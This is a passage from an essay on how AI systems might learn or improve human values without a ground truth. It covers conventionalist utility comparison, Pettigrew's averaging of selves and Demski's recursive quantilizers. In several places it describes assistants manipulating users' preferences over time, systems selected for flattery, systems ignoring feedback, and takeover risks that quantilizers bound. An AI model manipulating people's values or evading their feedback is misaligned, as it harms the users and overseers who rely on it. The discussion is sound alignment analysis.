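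An assistant that talked to Eve every day would have many chances to influence her. Carroll and colleagues point out that planning further ahead allows slower kinds of influence, such as teaching someone a complicated idea or manipulating their preferences over many steps. An assistant rewarded for Eve's agreement over a whole year could therefore gradually change her opinion.

Among language models, a small committed minority could overturn an established convention. If people behave similarly, an assistant could also affect a whole community by influencing only a few of them. If millions of couples used the same assistant, it could shift their rates in the same direction, and each couple would see their neighbours making similar agreements.

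### Why it matters whether there is a fact

If a navigation app persuaded drivers that a jammed road was clear, the sensors would show the drivers were wrong. If there is a fact about how Eve's losses compare with Adam's, the assistant may likewise have led her to a false belief. But on Narens and Skyrms's view, a rate of 1 is no less true than a rate of 5/3. Eve can object that she and Adam reached the new rate in a bad way, but not that the rate is false.

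Adam's lie about his starting point is easier to condemn, because he said something false about his own opinion when he claimed that his constant was 0.4. Eve is sincere when she tells Adam that her constant is now 1, and someone who refuses to move need not say anything false.

Even with a true rate, we would still need to judge how people reach agreement. If the true rate were 1.2, Adam's lie would bring the couple closer to it, from 1.67 to 1.27, but Eve could still reasonably complain that he had deceived her. A true rate would mainly provide a second way to catch manipulation, because an auditor could compare it with the rates people had agreed on. Without one, the auditor has to look at the conversations.

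A modest conventionalist, who thinks the facts rule out some rates but leave others open, can call some manipulated agreements false. Suppose the facts allow any rate between 1 and 3. The assistant leads Eve into error if it persuades her to accept a rate of 0.1, but not if it persuades her to accept 1 instead of 5/3, even though that change determines who washes up. The wider the range of acceptable rates, the more an AI system could influence people without leading them to accept a false one.

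### Conditions on how people reach agreement

Conventionalists can reply that they don't need a true rate to condemn what the assistant did. They can require that people give informed consent to any attempt to influence them, that everyone show good will, and that people be able to reverse an agreement later. All three conditions would help, but each is harder to apply to influence than to ordinary lies.

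Requiring informed consent would rule out secret persuasion. Eve might agree to let the assistant challenge her views on housework, just as people agree to therapy. But if the assistant asks for her consent afterwards, she may approve only because it has changed her mind. If it asks beforehand, she has to decide without knowing what it would be like to hold the new opinion. And she can give informed consent only if the assistant's developers know roughly how it might change her.

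Good will is hard to recognise. Narens and Skyrms say that Adam and Eve show good will when each moves closer to the other. But Adam could claim to start at 0.1 and then cover 40 per cent of the gap instead of a third. He would look more generous, but they would agree on 1.26 and Eve would still have to wash up. Good will must include honesty about where people start, and for an AI system it also depends on what its developers rewarded during training.

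Reversibility lets people correct agreements they regret, but someone whose values have changed may not regret the agreement or want to go back. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining a system on people's latest preferences may not free them either, since they may ask for more of the same. Recording what Eve thought before she used the assistant and showing it to her later would help. Developers could also randomly withhold the assistant's advice from some people and compare how the two groups' opinions change. A large difference would show that the assistant had influenced people, but not whether the influence was bad.

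These conditions also need a justification. If they are only conventions, a persuasive system could change them just as it changed the rate. People who got used to quick, pleasant agreements might stop caring whether the assistant had been honest with them, and then nothing would be wrong by their new standards.

A conventionalist could instead say it is simply true that people shouldn't deceive one another. This is consistent with Narens and Skyrms's view, which denies only that there are facts about how to compare people's utilities. But someone who rejects those facts because nobody could test them would have to explain how we can test whether deception is wrong.

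The conditions might also be justified by their benefit to everyone who accepts them. Adam and Eve could both lose if they compete by exaggerating, and neither can be sure of being the better liar, so both have a reason to prefer honesty. People could therefore agree on the conditions even if they disagreed about the rate. But someone who expects to win every such contest has much less reason to accept them, and a company whose AI system is more persuasive than any of its users may be in that position.

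## Whether values can improve when there is no fixed target

Suppose Adam and Eve live in a village where everyone, women included, gives a wife's loss a tenth of the weight of her husband's. Nobody lied to bring this about, and no persuasive assistant was involved. Adam is offered a job in another town. Turning it down would lower his utility by 1, and moving would lower Eve's by 9, because she would have to give up her own work. Her loss counts as 0.9, which is less than his, so they move.

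Accommodation would not change this rate, because Adam and Eve already have the same constant, and in Narens and Skyrms's model an agreement lasts whether it is good or bad. If Susanne moves to the village with a constant of 1, her neighbours may shift their constants partway towards hers, but they might equally shift them towards that of a newcomer whose constant was 0.01.

In *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), Saarinen objects that the convention people first reach may be a bad one, and that nothing in Narens and Skyrms's model moves them towards a better one. He compares the model with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's procedure for combining the values one person has at different times, and with the alignment researcher Abram Demski's proposal that AI systems revise one another's standards.

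### Averaging past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018) writes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He would dislike having less time for his friends. But he had watched other people become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with their friends, and he might change in the same way. He had to choose between deciding by his present values and deciding by the ones he would have as a parent. His answer, restated in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat himself as a group of selves with different values and choose the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities.

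Saarinen illustrates this with someone who is deciding whether to put 15 or 10 per cent of their income into a pension.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 25, 25 and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.67 | 6 |

Equal weights favour saving 10 per cent, and giving the future self half the weight favours 15 per cent. If the other two selves share the remaining weight equally, the answer changes when the future self's weight passes about 37 per cent.

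Pettigrew offers no formula for the weights. Following Parfit, he thinks they should depend on how closely the present self is connected to each past or future self. A past self has a stronger claim if it made sacrifices for its goals. In one of his cases, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has now lost all interest in music and wants to study physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. If she gave up a great deal to practise, her old ambition should count for more. A future self has a stronger claim if it will share more of the present self's beliefs, hopes and values, so Blandine's self next week probably has a stronger claim than her self in forty years.

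This makes the pension case harder to decide. Saarinen suggests giving the future self extra weight because that self is closer to retirement. But the retired self is also distant from the present one, so Pettigrew's test of shared beliefs and values would tend to reduce its weight, perhaps below the 37 per cent needed for the higher saving.

The weights also mean nothing until someone has fixed the units. If we halve the future self's numbers, its preferences stay the same, but with weights of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, saving 10 per cent then wins by 5 to 4.75. Halving a self's numbers has the same effect as halving its weight. Pettigrew spends a chapter on comparing utilities between selves, and considers the 0-to-1 rule and rules that hold some interval of utility fixed from one self to the next. Such an interval may be easier to find within one life than between two people. Someone who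 has always hated toothache, for example, could use it as the common unit, if they trust their memory of how bad it used to be. But one person's selves can't settle the units by accommodation, because the past self can no longer concede anything and the future self can't yet reply.

Selves can differ in their beliefs too. According to Saarinen, Pettigrew averages beliefs and utilities separately and then calculates expected utilities from the two averages. He avoids averaging the selves' rankings because of Arrow's theorem. However, his result can depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. Suppose Adam at forty is sure that he will be healthy at ninety. He values having extra money then at 8 if he is healthy, because he could travel, but at only 2 if he is ill. His older self is sure that he is ill, and values the money at 8 if he is ill, because it would pay for nursing, and at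 2 if he is healthy, because he no longer wants to travel. If we don't mention health, both selves value the money at 8, so the average is 8. If we do, the averaged beliefs give each state of health a probability of ½ and the averaged value of the money is 5 in both, so the result is 5. Pettigrew responds by describing the possibilities so finely that further detail would make no difference, but Saarinen finds no argument that such a description always exists.

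None of this makes a person's values better. If Adam expects to become an authoritarian in old age, Pettigrew's average includes his authoritarian self's values, weighted like any other self's by how closely that self is connected to him. Saarinen mainly objects that Pettigrew puts no limits on the values that go into the average.

People's being glad of a change afterwards is not a reliable sign that it was an improvement, as another of Pettigrew's cases shows. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad that she had this child rather than another. Her gladness will be sincere, but it's hardly a reason to conceive now. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices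 without forcing them.

Giang's case is more encouraging. He values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does. If he spends more time with Gail and changes, he can call the change an improvement by the standard he had before. The villagers might likewise want to value wives' interests more, but if none of them does, there is no such wish for an AI system to find.

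### Systems that judge one another

An ordinary optimiser picks the option with the highest score. *Explained Simply* gives the example of an AI system that has to calculate as many digits of pi as possible in a year, and might find that the most effective plan is to take over another supercomputer. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options. People first choose a distribution of options from which a random draw seems very unlikely to be disastrous. If disasters have a probability of c in that distribution and the quantilizer draws from the top fraction q, the probability of disaster is at most c/q. For example, if one plan in 10,000 involves a takeover and the quantilizer picks from the top 1 per cent, the risk is at most 1 in 100. It would be that high only if every takeover plan scored in the top 1 per cent.

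In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski applies this to the choice of AI systems themselves. He assumes that people can't write down a scoring rule that would be safe to maximise, a perfect method for learning one, or a perfect method for learning how to learn one. So he wants every level to remain open to correction. Each candidate system can answer ordinary questions and can also specify which systems it would be safe to choose from and how to score them.

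Suppose people want a system that gives advice on family quarrels. They start with a collection of candidate systems and a crude scoring rule, such as counting users' approving and disapproving clicks. In the first layer, they keep the top 10 per cent. In the second, they draw two systems at random from separate runs of the first. One proposes a new collection of candidates, the other proposes a new scoring rule, and they again keep the top 10 per cent. They repeat this in later layers until another round makes no difference. Because the two systems always come from separate runs, no system judges itself, and each can catch mistakes that the other makes.

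Scoring can become more intelligent in later layers. If Eve clicks to disapprove of a reply and then writes that she pressed the wrong button, the first rule will still count the click, but a later rule can take account of what she wrote. Demski wants the final system to be able to reinterpret feedback like this without being able to ignore people altogether, so the first layer always takes feedback literally. If people see a system do something stupid, they can rule out systems that behave this way, along with systems that fail to mark such behaviour down.

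This protection works best if all the feedback is available at the start. In practice, people would watch partly trained systems and add feedback as they went. Demski admits that such a system could ignore feedback on important matters where it was sure that people were wrong. Early in training, he would often restart training from scratch with the new feedback rather than trust the system to understand it.

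### What a fixed point would show

A set of standards has reached a fixed point when the systems that meet those standards would choose them again. A rule that rewards long answers fails this test if the systems it selects would rather reward clear ones. But a rule that rewards flattery may select systems that flatter and that then propose rewarding flattery, so repeating the process would not correct the rule.

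The result can also depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose a system's standard is the weight it gives to honesty over kindness, from 0 to 1. In each round, systems that started above ½ move halfway to 1, and those that started below ½ move halfway to 0. A system that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, while one that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Both 0 and 1 are fixed points, and a system at either would approve of its own standard and consider the other badly mistaken.

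Demski himself is worried because he expects many sets of values to be equally consistent. Each would attract the systems that start near it, and most would be catastrophic for people. To find a system that fits people's feedback closely, the quantilizer has to pick from a very small top fraction, q, of the starting distribution. If the share of catastrophic systems in that distribution, c, is larger than q, the limit on the risk, c/q, is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

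Repetition can also add risk. Suppose one starting system in 10,000 is catastrophic and each round keeps the top half of the previous round's systems. In the worst case, the catastrophic share doubles each round, and after 14 rounds every remaining system could be catastrophic. Demski hopes that better scoring could reduce the risk faster than repetition adds to it. If the first round had a risk of 1 in 1,000 and each later round had half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2 in 1,000. But the systems themselves would have to estimate these risks, and he points out that one bad estimate in the chain could lead to catastrophe.

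Demski also suggests considering only systems that differ slightly from one that is already good, and continuing only if each new system is better in every important respect. But a slight difference is hard to define. A new system might make only a small change to today's scoring rule, but that change could favour a successor that reverses the rule. He ends the post suspecting that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

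In the comments, a reviewer questioned whether systems need to learn at every level. He preferred a system that falls back on safe behaviour outside a list of approved situations that people could extend over time. If the method stopped working, they could notice and repair it. Demski replied that a powerful enough system would eventually break any fixed way of interpreting feedback, such as the noisy-choice model. The reviewer agreed about extremely powerful systems, but thought a fixed method could work for systems well beyond human ability, and that these could then help design the next generation. Demski was less comfortable with this, since a system only slightly more capable than any human could gradually shift people's values or influence the direction of alignment research.

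The reviewer's approach keeps people in charge of revisions, so values improve only as far as people improve them. In the village, the list of approved situations might well include advising Eve to give up her job.

### Saarinen's ranking

Saarinen judges the three procedures by whether they lead to desirable behaviour and whether they stay open to revision instead of treating some set of values as final. He ranks Demski's procedure first because it explicitly includes both improvement and the possibility of adding another layer. Narens and Skyrms's comes second. Its conventions can change, and it is the only one that deals directly with comparisons between people, but two people could use it to agree on robbing a bank. Pettigrew's comes last because it doesn't restrict a person's future values, and someone who became more closed-minded over time would also become less open to revision.

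The procedures would rank differently by ease of use. Saarinen thinks it would be fairly simple to program a weighted average of selves, or agents who adjust their guesses about each other, but he is unsure how anyone would program recursive quantilizers. He announced a small experiment to compare the procedures, but he doesn't appear to have published it. His CV, last updated in March 2026, still lists the experiments as in progress, with no results.

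The ranking gives Demski's procedure a lot of credit for improvement that nobody has shown it would produce. Saarinen says each layer should perform better because the previous one vetted it, but a layer that flatters people could approve another that does the same. He also assumes that people have instilled some standard of desirable behaviour at the start. Narens and Skyrms's model would also do better on his first criterion if we could assume that people started with good constants.

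Demski's procedure also doesn't determine whose standard to start with. If Adam's starting rule counts Eve's units at 1 and hers counts them at 3, the layers might make each rule more consistent without bringing the two any closer. Saarinen recommends developing a version that takes comparisons between people into account. One commenter on his post suggested first aggregating across people and across time, then refining the result with Demski's procedure. But this would make the problem of units worse. If Adam and Eve each have three selves, there are six scales, and someone would have to choose five conversion rates to put them all on one.

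### Revising the rules for revision

In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner advised spending less effort on rules such as how to weigh past and future selves, and more on rules for what makes a rule good. He thought this would take less work, since nobody has time to write down a complete ethics for an AI system, and that it was necessary, since nobody could write one anyway. He also thought it was unavoidable, because a clever enough system will realise that it can modify itself and will have to decide which modifications to make.

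Saarinen agreed, but replied that rules for judging rules also need justification, as do the rules for judging those, apparently without end. In practice people have to stop somewhere, and he sees Demski's fixed point as the level at which further justification makes no meaningful difference. That may be a sensible place to stop, but someone who answers every challenge by quoting the same holy book has also reached such a level, and most people would want to know more before trusting the book.

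A rule for revising values can still help even if it doesn't specify which values are right. It might require a system to keep a record of earlier standards, or to test a change on a few users before adopting it for everyone. Rules like these make mistakes easier to undo, though people still have to recognise the mistakes.

### Learning to see the same world

Roman Leventov, another commenter, accepted most of the assumptions behind the conventions approach but thought it made little sense for powerful AI systems to learn the values of less capable humans. He proposed that humans instead learn the causal models that the systems use, to make better-informed judgements of their own. *Yet another way to think about the alignment problem* describes two agents with different measurements of a system and different interests in how to manage it. They look for a shared model that both regard as a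 generalisation of their own, then for a plan that both consider beneficial, though neither has to understand how the other reached that judgement. Leventov adds that AI systems would need to generalise in the way humans do, or the two sides might never find a shared model.

Suppose an AI system recommends cutting down some of the trees in the village wood. Eve objects because she loves the birds there. The system's model predicts that more light will bring more insects and therefore more birds. If Eve can follow this reasoning and check it against other woods, she may come to support the plan without changing her values. The ground truth for this improvement in her judgement is a fact about birds.

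This is probably the least controversial kind of improvement, and it could achieve a lot. The villagers may believe that women feel disappointment less than men do, and might change their rate if they learned otherwise. But Adam and Eve could agree about every fact and still have constants of 1 and 3. They may also find several plans that benefit both of them. If one gives Adam 5 and Eve 1, and another gives Adam 1 and Eve 5, they can't choose between them using a shared model alone. Leventov sets bargaining power aside. In *AI alignment as a translation problem* he also sets aside the possibility that agents will manipulate each other's beliefs, which is a large omission when the more capable party is doing the teaching.

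### Does improvement need a ground truth?

Petersen suggests that judging between final values requires a further standard. If so, anyone who says that values have improved must have such a standard in mind, and it may be the ground truth they meant to do without.

Saarinen seems to rely on a ground truth, since he believes each situation has a right way to behave. On his view, a system would improve by behaving rightly in more situations, but it would still need a way to find out when it had behaved wrongly.

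Other kinds of improvement don't require a fixed target. Eve can correct her beliefs about birds, and Giang can become more like the person he wants to be. People can also make their agreements more consistent. Adam, Eve and Susanne had agreed rates in pairs, and when those rates contradicted one another, they had a reason to change at least one, even if none was true. But many different changes would have made the rates consistent, and consistency gave them no reason to prefer one change to another. Giang's standard is also limited, because someone who wanted to become crueler could improve by it too.

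The village's rate might pass all these tests if the villagers have no false beliefs about what women feel, apply the rate consistently, and don't wish to change. A modest conventionalist can still call a move from 0.1 to 1 an improvement, if the facts rule out 0.1. On the stronger view, no rate is truer than another. Villagers before and after the move would be equally horrified by each other's rate.

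So anyone who is sure that the village would get better by giving up its old rate has a reason to doubt the stronger view. Defenders of that view can reply that the old rate was wrong because it was unfair, not because it misrepresented how much women lose. This reply doesn't require any fact about how utilities compare, but it does require a fact about fairness, which an AI system would then have to learn.
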